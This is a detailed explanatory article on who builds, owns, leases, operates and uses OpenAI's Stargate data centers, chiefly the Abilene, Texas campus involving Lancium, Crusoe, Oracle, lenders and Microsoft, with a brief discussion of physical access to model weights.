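# Who builds, owns, operates and uses OpenAI's Stargate data centers

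## What Stargate is and what a data center contract covers

Stargate is OpenAI's program of very large data centers for artificial intelligence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains and runs its models in them, but other companies own the buildings at the main sites. At the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, the machines run on Oracle's cloud. Few of the contracts between these companies are public, so outsiders rely on press releases, stock-market filings, permits and many news reports that cite unnamed sources. Some terms, including "Stargate" itself, mean different things in different accounts.

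### The announcement and the name

President Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank joined him. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint text by OpenAI and SoftBank released that day, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, would supply the first equity. Son would be chairman. SoftBank would have "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility".

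The text does not define "financial responsibility" or "operational responsibility". Financial responsibility presumably meant raising the money. Operational responsibility is less clear because, according to a later passage, Oracle, OpenAI and the chip designer NVIDIA would "build and operate this computing system" together. The text does not specify who would run the buildings.

In 2024, before the Stargate company existed, Microsoft and OpenAI used the name for a planned supercomputer that would cost about $100 billion. Articles from that year about "Stargate" refer to that machine.

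The "new company" of January 2025 is Stargate LLC, a joint venture incorporated in Delaware. The Information, a technology news site, reported that month that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion for a 40% share, and that Oracle and MGX would put in $7 billion each. Together, that is $52 billion, about a tenth of the target, and limited partners and lenders were to provide the rest.

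Within six months OpenAI was using the name more loosely. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to build 4.5 gigawatts of capacity on top of the 800 megawatts already under way at Abilene. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) According to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025), Altman told employees in a memo that this deal should take the company past the $500 billion commitment. He was therefore counting a deal with Oracle toward the joint venture's target. By April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI described Stargate as a "long-term effort" with many partners whose "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". OpenAI also wrote that it had committed in January 2025 to 10 gigawatts by 2029 and had already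 passed that mark, although the joint text of January 2025 has a figure in dollars and none in gigawatts.

### What became of Stargate LLC

As a company, Stargate probably amounted to very little in mid-2025. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors at the time that it was "not formed yet". Siegler, a technology commentator, quoted her remark that July alongside a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank and OpenAI could not agree on where to build. A company can exist on paper in Delaware and still lack money, staff and settled terms, which may be all that Catz meant.

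OpenAI meanwhile looked for sites of its own. Its executives suggested turning Stargate into a separate entity that would build the facilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which relays The Information. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, published in February 2026 and also drawn from The Information, reports that lenders would not back billion-dollar projects from a company with heavy losses, so OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. Three people involved had told The Information that the joint venture had hired nobody and was not actively developing any data centers. The three companies declined to comment.

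Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. The same report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, quoted OpenAI as calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Most of the other reporting relies on unnamed people, and two of the three articles trace back to one outlet, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

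The list of company abbreviations in SoftBank Group's July 2026 annual report (SoftBank Group, 2026) includes a subsidiary that develops and builds American data centers but not Stargate LLC, though such a list need not include every joint venture. Stronger evidence is that the companies publicly identified as owners and tenants at the sites in Abilene and Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio, are all other firms. As of late 2026, the best guess is that Stargate LLC neither owns nor runs any data centers.

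### What stands on a site

An AI data center is built in layers, starting with the land. SB Energy is a SoftBank company that builds power plants and data centers. Its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a federal permitting document, lists about 2,700 acres of private land for the Ohio campus.

A data center also needs electricity. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion worth of transmission lines for the Ohio site. At a much smaller SB Energy project in Austin, Texas, the local utility, Austin Energy, is doing part of this work by completing the substation and grid upgrades, according to SB Energy's stock-market filing, quoted by Haaland (2026) in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*.

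The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists one data center in Milam County as a single-story building of 548,950 square feet (nearly 13 acres), with an estimated cost of $470 million. It contains four data halls (the rooms where the servers stand), supporting infrastructure, offices and a loading dock. The loading dock is relevant to security because new servers come in that way and broken parts may go out.

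In the closed-loop cooling systems that OpenAI describes for Abilene and Ohio, pumps push liquid through the server racks, where it absorbs heat from the chips. Pipes carry the liquid outdoors, where fans cool it by blowing air across the pipes, and the same liquid then returns to the racks. Because the building's plumbing runs up to the servers, the companies have to settle by contract whose technicians maintain the last few feet of pipe.

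The servers can cost far more than everything around them. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Ohio campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Several networks connect the equipment. The GPU fabric is the fast network that joins a cluster's AI chips so that thousands of them can work on one model. A separate management network lets technicians start, update and repair servers remotely. The building usually also has a control network for pumps, fans and circuit breakers. Outside lines carry data in and out.

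Each of these can have a different owner. In Austin, an SB Energy affiliate bought the property, the utility is upgrading the grid connection, and a SoftBank affiliate is renting the data center.

### The common contracts

Most data center contracts differ in how much the customer gets, from bare soil to a running computer.

Under a ground lease, the customer rents only the land, often for decades, and constructs its own building. If a ranching family rents 300 acres to a developer for 50 years, the developer owns the data halls during the lease, and the family normally has no role in what happens inside them.

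A powered shell is a finished building exterior with an electricity supply and little else. A cloud company that rents one might get walls, a roof and 60 megawatts of power delivered to the edge of the building, then spend a year installing its own cooling and electrical equipment. The company therefore controls nearly everything inside the building.

In a build-to-suit lease, the developer builds to the tenant's specification and the tenant commits in advance. The Milam County deal is structured this way. Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm on the investment, describes a 1.2-gigawatt lease between OpenAI and SB Energy, and a partnership that combines OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's construction and energy supply.

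In a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Almost any building lease can be triple-net. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on SB Energy's bond sale, describes the Austin project as a turnkey data center, meaning one ready for servers on the first day, under a long-term triple-net lease. Haaland quotes the lease terms from the filing as 15 years and about $2.5 billion in total. That is about $167 million a year for 50 megawatts of computing capacity, presumably excluding the computers.

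A triple-net tenant pays for maintenance but does not necessarily do it. According to filing text reproduced by Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches new stock listings, SB Energy expects income from leases and also from "service level agreements", which are promises to keep a service (power or cooling, say) within set limits. A landlord can therefore rent out a building and also be paid to run it, so an outsider cannot tell from the type of lease alone who employs the technicians.

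With colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents space in a hall, often shared with other customers, that the provider powers, cools and guards. A bank, for example, might keep forty racks in a locked cage and decide who gets a key, while the provider's guards control entry to the building.

Bare-metal cloud gives customers more control than other cloud services. The customer rents physical servers and controls them without the provider's software running on their main processors. An AI company could reserve ten thousand such servers for five years without leasing a building or sending any employees there. The provider's staff would still replace failed parts, and its management network would connect to every machine. Oracle is among the companies that sell servers this way.

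These contracts can be layered, with one company leasing a site and renting its computing capacity to another. At Narvik in Norway, the British company Nscale developed a site where OpenAI had planned to get capacity directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft then took over the lease, and OpenAI was to rent capacity from Microsoft.

Other agreements are purely financial. Oracle and OpenAI reportedly split the cost of delays and overruns on their 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and share any savings. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the Ohio campus.

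### Six roles

It is safer to ask who does each of six jobs separately, because neither a company's name nor the type of contract is enough to tell who does what.

| Role | The company that... | What it typically brings near the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Builder (developer) | plans the site and manages its construction | construction crews, electricians, suppliers of control equipment |
| Landlord | owns the buildings and rents them out; it may be a joint venture | inspectors, with whatever right of entry the lease grants |
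| Tenant | holds the lease on the buildings | its own staff and contractors, and often the rules on who may enter |
| Facility operator | keeps power, cooling and the building running | technicians on every shift, and software that controls pumps and breakers |
| Compute operator | installs, runs and repairs the servers and their network | technicians who open the servers, and the management network |
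| User | runs its software and models on the servers; at these sites, OpenAI | remote logins, and the models themselves |

One company can hold several roles. According to Deutscher, SB Energy leads construction of the Ohio campus and will own and operate it, while OpenAI is the tenant and user.

Companies and reporters use "operate" both for running a data center's building and for running its computers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published SB Energy's announcement that OpenAI had selected the company to "build and operate" the Milam County site. Three months later, Tom's Hardware, relaying the Financial Times, wrote that SoftBank would own and develop "the Texas data center" and OpenAI would design and operate it. Tom's Hardware does not name the county, but the terms match those that The Decoder gives for Milam. The natural reading is that SB Energy would run the power and cooling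 and OpenAI would run the servers, in which case both statements can be true. One of them could also be wrong, and only the contract would settle the question.

The roles matter for security because they give different levels of access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer spends heavily on computing to find good values for the weights, but the results are ordinary data that fit on a few drives. Anyone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it and without the owner monitoring that use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its newest model in April 2026, at Abilene, so the weights of a leading model have been on those servers. Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit between sites, but the chips ordinarily need them unencrypted to train or run the model. A compute operator's technician with a server open on the bench, or an administrator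 on the management network, therefore has closer access to the weights than a landlord's inspector does. The builder's electricians may leave before the first server arrives, but that only partly reduces the risk because the controllers they installed stay connected to the building's network.

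## The builder and the landlord at Abilene

Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land at the Abilene site and leases part of it to the developer, Crusoe. Crusoe and two investment firms own the buildings on that land through a joint venture, which leases them to Oracle. Neither lease is public.

### Land and electricity

Lancium was in Abilene about three years before Crusoe. The city annexed more than 800 acres for Lancium's "Clean Campus" in 2021, according to *Lancium*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the original plan was to mine cryptocurrency. Developers changed the plan after ChatGPT set off the AI boom.

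The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), which recruits employers to the city, calls Lancium the "owner and master developer" of the campus. By March 2025 Lancium had developed a 200-megawatt substation, which lowers the grid's voltage to a level that buildings can use, and a one-gigawatt substation was under construction. Baxtel reports that a contractor finished energizing the campus's 345-kilovolt substation, presumably the larger of the two, in March 2026. The smaller substation can supply roughly what the first two buildings need, so the other six depend on the larger one or on gas turbines.

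Lancium also does what Crusoe (2025) calls "power orchestration", which presumably means deciding, hour by hour, how much electricity to take from the grid, batteries and generators. This work continues as long as the campus runs, so Lancium is more involved than a landowner who only collects rent. It also has its own lenders. JSA, a public relations firm that has worked for Lancium, describes a $600 million debt package for Lancium's campuses, beginning with Abilene.

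Crusoe's law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), negotiated a "complex ground lease" for the site but does not disclose its term, its rent or the rights it grants. It is unknown, for instance, whether Lancium may enter the area around the data halls.

### Crusoe as the builder

Crusoe, once a cryptocurrency miner, broke ground in June 2024. The first phase was two buildings with about a million square feet of floor space and 206 megawatts of capacity. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips a year later, and in September 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud.

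Work on six more buildings began in March 2025. The full campus is to have eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from one investor's law firm, gives a total of 32 data halls, or four per building.

Crusoe also built the power plant. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* concludes from permits and satellite images that Crusoe installed 360 megawatts of gas turbines between December 2024 and January 2026. O'Brien reports that Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid.

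Up to 9,000 people work on the Abilene site, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). Souders, an Oracle executive, writes of "our partners' construction crews" but also of "Oracle's data center in Abilene". Tenants often call buildings they rent their own, so a casual "Oracle's" or "Crusoe's" is poor evidence of ownership.

Two buildings were in service in March 2026, the date of the latest clear count, and Crusoe expected the other six by the end of the year. Construction continued in late June, and more buildings have probably started up since then. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, forecasts more than 700 megawatts live by December 2026, a little over half of the planned total.

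### Who owns the buildings

Crusoe first planned to be the only landlord, writing in its July announcement that it "will own and develop the data center" (Crusoe, 2024). In October, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a firm that invests in data centers and advises on them.

The October text calls the deal a "forward takeout". This means investors commit to take over a building once it is finished, so the developer gets its money back and can start on the next site. Blue Owl's funds and Primary would "jointly sponsor" a data center that Crusoe designed, built and operated. This suggests that the two investors would own most or all of the first two buildings.

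The terms for the second phase look different. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) named itself a sponsor of the six new buildings, alongside Blue Owl's funds and Primary. Crusoe may therefore have a bigger share of these buildings than of the first two, but the split is not public. The May announcement also put the whole venture at $15 billion. That figure evidently includes the earlier $3.4 billion, because RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas* gives the remaining $11.6 billion as the amount for the second phase.

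State records show the companies through which the partners hold the buildings. *Data Centers in Texas*, the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' register of data centers with a sales tax exemption, lists Abilene DC 1, LLC as an owner of the first two buildings and six similar companies, DC 3 to DC 8, as owners of the rest. The first entry also lists Lancium as an owner, but this may be out of date, since the entry took effect in May 2022, long before Crusoe arrived. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record for Building 4 gives the owner as "Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC". This is probably the parent of the six companies, since the numbers match the six buildings of the second phase.

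Crusoe is both the builder and part of the landlord. Its work as builder ends when the last building is finished, but the landlord's role lasts as long as the buildings do and can pass to new owners. For example, Blue Owl's funds could sell their stake to a pension fund, and the same technicians would keep working at the site.

### The lenders

Most of the $15 billion is borrowed. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) describes a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan Chase arranged for the first phase. In May 2025, a group of lenders led by JPMorgan lent another $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). The two loans total $9.4 billion, about 63% of the $15 billion. Sacra reports similar figures, with $9.6 billion in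 debt and $5 billion in equity.

At Abilene, Blue Owl's funds are partners in the venture that owns the buildings, and JPMorgan's group lends to that venture, although a Primary executive refers to "financial lenders like Blue Owl" in the May 2025 announcement.

A construction lender normally has no part in running a building. It takes a mortgage, sends inspectors to check progress before it releases each installment of the loan, and may need to approve changes to the main lease. If the owner stops paying, the lender can take the building and sell it. A large tenant usually insists on a separate agreement that its lease will survive such a sale. The Abilene loan agreements are not public, so this paragraph describes ordinary practice, which may not match the actual terms.

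### The lease and what the landlord keeps

The companies' announcements describe the tenant only as a "Fortune 100" company with a long-term lease on the entire project. Commercial Observer identifies it as Oracle, and the Comptroller's register lists Oracle America Cloud Services, LLC as the occupant of all eight buildings. OpenAI does not appear in those entries. If OpenAI has no lease of its own, it would ordinarily have to raise any complaint about the landlord through Oracle.

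The length of the lease is less certain. Sacra gives 15 years, but no published contract supports the figure. It is plausible, because SB Energy's Austin lease also runs for 15 years. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes another 15-year lease at a Texas AI site, which the tenant can extend three times by five years each. If Oracle's lease on the first buildings began in 2025, a 15-year term would end around 2040. Oracle would then normally remove its servers and return the buildings to the joint venture. The ground lease may set a later date for the land and everything on it to return to Lancium.

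A lease of a whole building normally lets the tenant keep everyone else out, including the owner, subject to any rights the landlord reserves. Few of the usual reservations are on record for Abilene.

The Comptroller's register helps with one of them because it lists an "operator" for each building. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions* defines an operator as whoever "controls access" to the data center. For the eight Oracle buildings, the listed operators are Oracle America, Inc. and one or two Lancium companies.

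| What a landlord commonly keeps | Public evidence for Abilene |
|---|---|
| Entry for inspections and repairs, usually after notice | None; this is usual practice only |
| Roads, fences and other common areas | Lancium is a registered operator with some control of access, but the register has no map or list of doors |
| Substations and power lines | Baxtel lists Lancium as owner of the electrical infrastructure |
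| On-site generators | Kirkland & Ellis counts 300 megawatts of generation as part of the joint venture's project |
| Cooling plant | Crusoe designed it as part of the buildings; the joint venture probably owns it, but the maintenance terms are not public |

The register does not list Crusoe among the operators. But in a July 2026 press release, Crusoe and Lancium describe a division of labor, already in use at Abilene, in which Crusoe "designs, builds, and operates" the data center (reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus in Childress*, 2026). Both documents can be right if Crusoe runs the cooling and electrical equipment while Oracle and Lancium decide who can enter. The register is also a tax document, and under the statute an application has to name only those owners and operators who will claim the exemption (reproduced in FindLaw,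 2026). Crusoe's absence is therefore weak evidence that it has no control over access.

The landlord probably owns much of what is inside the buildings. The state's record for Building 4 describes a $384 million project, not funded by the tenant, to build out data halls and an office in an existing shell. That is probably more than the shell cost, since Lockwood, whose website tracks AI supercomputers, gives $292 million for another Abilene building of the same size. Oracle evidently did not rent an empty shell and finish it. If the landlord's side paid for the halls, it probably also owns the pipes and electrical gear in them, and its repair crews may have good reason to enter a room full of running servers.

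### The 600 megawatts that OpenAI dropped

In September 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced plans for another 600 megawatts at Abilene, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). The expansion required new buildings next to the existing eight and a new lease from Crusoe, but the companies never completed the lease.

On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped their plan to expand the Abilene site after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg added that Meta was considering the site. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed the decision on X the same day, writing that the company had "considered expanding" the site further but had put the capacity elsewhere.

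The reasons are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* relays a report by The Information that the expansion site would have no power for about a year. By then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips, and OpenAI would have committed to new buildings filled with older chips. Other coverage pointed to a winter cooling failure on the existing campus. These explanations are compatible, and the power delay seems the strongest because it would also have made the financing harder to justify.

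Oracle responded on 9 March in a post on X, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). It called recent media activity about the site "false and incorrect" and said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", that two buildings were fully operational, and that it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts it had promised OpenAI under their separate agreement of July 2025. All of this could be true without contradicting Bloomberg's report, which was about a lease for additional buildings. Oracle did not mention that lease, so someone who read only its post could easily have concluded that the expansion was still going ahead. Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, replied that the two companies were "not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track.

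A second Oracle post the next day is harder to defend. In it, Oracle said the Abilene site was on schedule and called any claim of delay to its planned capacity "inaccurate". In March 2025 Crusoe had expected to complete the second phase in mid-2026. On 27 March 2026, less than three weeks after Oracle's post, Crusoe (2026) gave a completion date of the end of 2026. By Crusoe's published dates, the second phase was therefore running about half a year late. Oracle may have meant a delivery schedule in its contract that differs from Crusoe's public one.

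### Microsoft moves in next door

With OpenAI and Oracle out, Crusoe needed another customer for the expansion. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta, to keep rival chipmaker AMD from supplying the site. No deal with Meta followed. On 24 March, *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene* (Shih, 2026) cited reports that Microsoft would lease 700 megawatts from Crusoe. Three days later, Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft, with two buildings and its own power plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027.

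The 700-megawatt and 900-megawatt figures probably describe the same project. Each new building should supply 336 megawatts to the computers, or 672 for the pair, which rounds to 700. The 900-megawatt figure is the capacity of the power plant, which also has to power the cooling.

Sources disagree on whether Microsoft rented the site or bought it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) describes the site as "ultimately being acquired by Microsoft" and lists Microsoft as the owner. Shih's note describes a lease, and Lockwood cites a Bloomberg headline that Microsoft would "rent" the data center. Crusoe's announcement mentions neither a sale nor a lease.

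The evidence suggests that Microsoft leases the two new buildings. Crusoe and Lancium said in their July 2026 press release that the buildings are on "adjacent Lancium-owned land", so Microsoft did not buy the ground. The Comptroller added the buildings to its register in June 2026 and listed their owners as Abilene DC 9, LLC and Abilene DC 10, LLC, which continue the series of names used for the Oracle buildings. When Microsoft owns a Texas data center, as it does in San Antonio, the register lists "Microsoft Corporation" as the owner. Epoch AI also describes the chips as Microsoft's, and that part is likely correct, since a tenant normally brings its own servers. Most likely, Microsoft took over the project as a customer and some writers shortened this to "acquired".

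The register currently lists the owner companies, not Microsoft, as the occupants of the two buildings. This is only weak evidence against a Microsoft lease, because the registration numbers for Oracle's buildings suggest that the register listed other occupants there before Oracle, and the listing may likewise change to Microsoft here.

Oracle's lease on eight buildings evidently did not give it or OpenAI control of the land next door. Some tenants negotiate a right of first refusal over neighboring space or a veto over competitors. If Oracle had either, it did not stop Crusoe from talking to Meta and then signing Microsoft. O'Brien reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, though the two increasingly develop AI separately. Meta, which could have been the neighbor instead, has no such stake to soften its rivalry with OpenAI.

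The new tenant will be in separate buildings nearby, and nothing public suggests that it will share data halls or a computer network with Oracle. Texas tax law gives the landlord a reason to keep the two apart. A large data center project must have a single occupant to qualify for the state's tax exemption, which covers servers, cooling equipment and electricity for up to 20 years. Putting a second company's servers into one of Oracle's buildings could endanger this very large tax break.

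The two campuses will still overlap in some ways. Crusoe is building on both, so its managers and contractors may work on both. Lancium owns the land under both campuses and is a registered operator, with some control over access, at all ten buildings.

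## The operator and the user at Abilene

Four companies have been called an "operator" at Abilene or in the wider project. Crusoe calls itself one, the Texas tax register lists Oracle and Lancium as operators, and the January 2025 announcement gave OpenAI "operational responsibility" for Stargate. These descriptions can all be true, because the word can refer to running the building or running the computers, and is also used more loosely.

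For example, the facility operator fixes a pump in the yard if it stops, while the compute operator fixes a single server that overheats when coolant is flowing normally.

OpenAI's "operational responsibility" was probably for the joint venture, Stargate LLC, rather than for either of these jobs. Ghaffary, Ford and Chang reported in *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Bloomberg Businessweek, May 2025) that OpenAI was responsible for Stargate LLC's operations. According to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, Stargate has no financial involvement in Abilene. OpenAI's role in the joint venture therefore gave it no obvious role in running this campus.

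| Task at Abilene | Who most likely does it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managing substations and grid power | Lancium | Company statements and a trade directory |
| Running the on-site gas generators | Crusoe, with outside help | Unnamed sources |
| Running cooling and electrical equipment in the buildings | Crusoe | Company statement; no public contract |
| Installing and repairing servers | Oracle | Job advertisements, a general securities filing and news reports |
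| Running the cloud software | Oracle | Company statements |
| Training and running AI models | OpenAI | Company statements and news reports |

### Oracle as tenant and compute operator

Oracle rents the eight buildings, fills them with Nvidia servers and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. The servers are part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the cloud that Oracle also sells to other businesses. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had been "rapidly filling buildings on the site with servers", which OpenAI was using to train and deploy its products (reprinted in full in Insurance Journal, 2026).

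Oracle was recruiting for this work in early 2025, before the first racks arrived. DCD, a data center trade publication, found at least 35 openings for data center technicians at Abilene and several more for night technicians. Oracle also wanted a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads and a physical security manager. Every applicant had to be willing to live within 50 miles of the site. The night jobs suggest that Oracle planned to run the servers itself, and DCD concluded that the data center "appears to be run by Oracle".

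Oracle may have hired more or fewer people than it advertised for, but the numbers in its job advertisements are plausible. Ghaffary and colleagues report that Crusoe promised local officials 357 full-time jobs at the finished campus. If Oracle wanted about 35 technicians for the first two buildings, it would need about 140 for all eight, leaving more than 200 jobs for guards, managers and the people who run the power and cooling.

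Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes its cloud as "managed by Oracle employees within a global network of data centers". This refers to Oracle's cloud in general, so it is weaker evidence about Abilene than the job advertisements are, but nothing suggests that Abilene is an exception.

### Who owns the chips

Oracle probably owns most or all of the chips. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene and lease the computing power to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) and DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* repeat that report and do not independently confirm it.

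The price works out at about $100,000 per GB200, which combines two graphics processors with a central processor. Oracle's total for the servers is more than two and a half times the $15 billion that the landlord's joint venture is spending on the rest of the campus.

OpenAI's accounts support this. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million, enough to buy about 460 of these chips. At the end of March, OpenAI had less than $750 million of lease liabilities and about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for rented computing. American accounting rules generally require a company to record a liability when it leases a specific asset and controls its use. Two Abilene buildings were in service by then, so leasing those buildings or their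 servers would probably have produced a much larger lease liability.

Some of Oracle's newer large AI contracts differ in that the customer either pays for the chips in advance or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. Oracle (2026) told investors in June 2026 that such contracts accounted for most of the growth in its order book over the previous two quarters. These terms covered $75 billion of hardware. Oracle presumably owns the chips that customers prepay for, but customers who supply their own probably keep title to them. Oracle did not name the customers or the sites. The first Abilene buildings are unlikely to be among them, because Oracle was delivering racks there in June 2025, months before it signed those contracts.

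Ownership would make little difference to who has physical access to the machines. Even if OpenAI owned every chip at Abilene, Oracle's technicians might still install and repair them.

### Who runs the power and cooling

Crusoe most likely runs the power and cooling from day to day. Its July 2026 press release with Lancium describes Crusoe as the data center's operator. Crusoe was advertising the same service for a new campus at the time, so it had a commercial reason to present itself as an operator.

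A report less flattering to Crusoe supports the same conclusion. *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns*, a Bloomberg article by Torrence, Lim and colleagues (2026), cites people familiar with the site who said that Crusoe had trouble running the gas generators, which implies that running them was its job. VoltaGrid, another power company, then came in to help. The sources are anonymous, but they were describing a failure and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Crusoe's role.

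In its *Form 10-K*, Oracle says of data centers that other companies provide, "We do not control the operation of these third-party data centers", and warns that they could suffer power loss, break-ins or misconduct by those companies. This is consistent with Oracle's statement that its employees manage the cloud if the warning is about the buildings and the statement is about the computers. The warning does not mention Abilene, and because companies write such passages broadly, it may not describe every building that Oracle rents.

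One of the Abilene job advertisements, for a senior commissioning engineer, is some evidence of Oracle's involvement in the facility. Commissioning means testing a building's equipment before anyone relies on it, for example by heating a data hall as servers would and then cutting the grid supply. But a tenant about to install $40 billion of chips would want to test the cooling no matter who ran it afterwards. DCD's list includes no electricians or cooling mechanics, whom Oracle would need if it ran the plant with its own staff.

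Oracle's praise for Crusoe does not settle the matter either. Crusoe (2025) quotes Mahesh Thiagarajan, an Oracle executive, on Crusoe's leadership in "design, engineering and construction". The passage does not mention operation, but it marked the opening of the first buildings, so construction was the natural subject.

The division of work between Crusoe and Oracle is least certain where their responsibilities meet. In many liquid-cooled data centers, a heat exchanger separates the building's coolant from the coolant that runs through the servers. Crusoe may be responsible for the building's side and Oracle for the servers' side. Oracle would then have to deal with a leak inside a rack, although Crusoe's pumps would be moving the heat away.

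### What OpenAI does as the user

OpenAI decides which models to train and run on the servers. Its engineers can work remotely, so OpenAI does not need a large staff in Abilene, but it does employ people to deal with the companies that run its sites.

OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Infrastructure Partnership Delivery Lead* describes a position responsible for Stargate programs at "partner-operated datacenter campuses". The lead manages a major partnership from construction until the computers are ready, coordinates the construction, facilities and hardware teams, and sets up "escalation paths", or agreed rules on whom to call when a problem needs a more senior decision. The advertisement does not name Oracle or Abilene.

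The position is remote, whereas Oracle's technicians had to live near the site. OpenAI evidently wanted someone to coordinate its partners and press them for results. But the advertisement also mentions OpenAI's own teams for data center operations, hardware deployment and networking. Some of their members may visit or work in Abilene, though OpenAI has not published how many.

According to public reports, OpenAI has no lease at Abilene and does not employ the people who run the cooling or repair the servers. It therefore presumably needs Oracle's agreement to replace Crusoe, bring in a different cloud company or rent out an idle data hall. If a pump fails, OpenAI can demand that Oracle get it fixed and move its work to another site where it has spare capacity.

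Altman did not sound eager for OpenAI to take a bigger role. He told Ghaffary and colleagues that the company might not be involved in building data centers at all if it could get enough computing power some other way.

OpenAI still has considerable bargaining power because it can refuse to buy more capacity, but Oracle can look for other customers. The Information, citing someone involved in the talks, reported that Oracle still planned to expand at Abilene for another AI customer after OpenAI declined the space, and dropped the plan some weeks later.

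### The capacity contract

OpenAI's largest known agreement with Oracle, which they announced in July 2025, is for 4.5 gigawatts. Capacity, a digital infrastructure publication, puts OpenAI's Oracle commitment at $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, or $300 billion in total. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, appears to use the same total and lists a DCD article about a reported deal among its sources. The contract is not public.

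At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $638 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. If that figure included the whole $300 billion, OpenAI would account for about 47% of it. Oracle warns in its *Form 10-K* that some of its cloud business depends on a small number of large customers, and that losing one could leave it paying for data centers it does not need.

It is unclear whether the $300 billion covers Abilene. The 4.5 gigawatts are in addition to the capacity that was already being developed there. The payments start in 2027, but OpenAI has been using the first buildings since 2025, so it must be paying for them under another agreement or under undisclosed terms of this one.

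When Crusoe started building, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. DCD reports that Oracle originally planned to supply the computing to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and OpenAI would use it through Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI use other providers, as long as Microsoft had the right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy from Oracle directly.

Oracle's lease on the buildings probably outlasts its contract with OpenAI. DBTA, again citing the Financial Times, reports a 15-year lease, while the reported payments from OpenAI end after five years. Oracle says its leases "typically do not align" with its customer contracts. If OpenAI's Abilene agreement also ends around 2031, Oracle could have the buildings for almost another decade and might sell the capacity to someone else.

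### The chain of contracts

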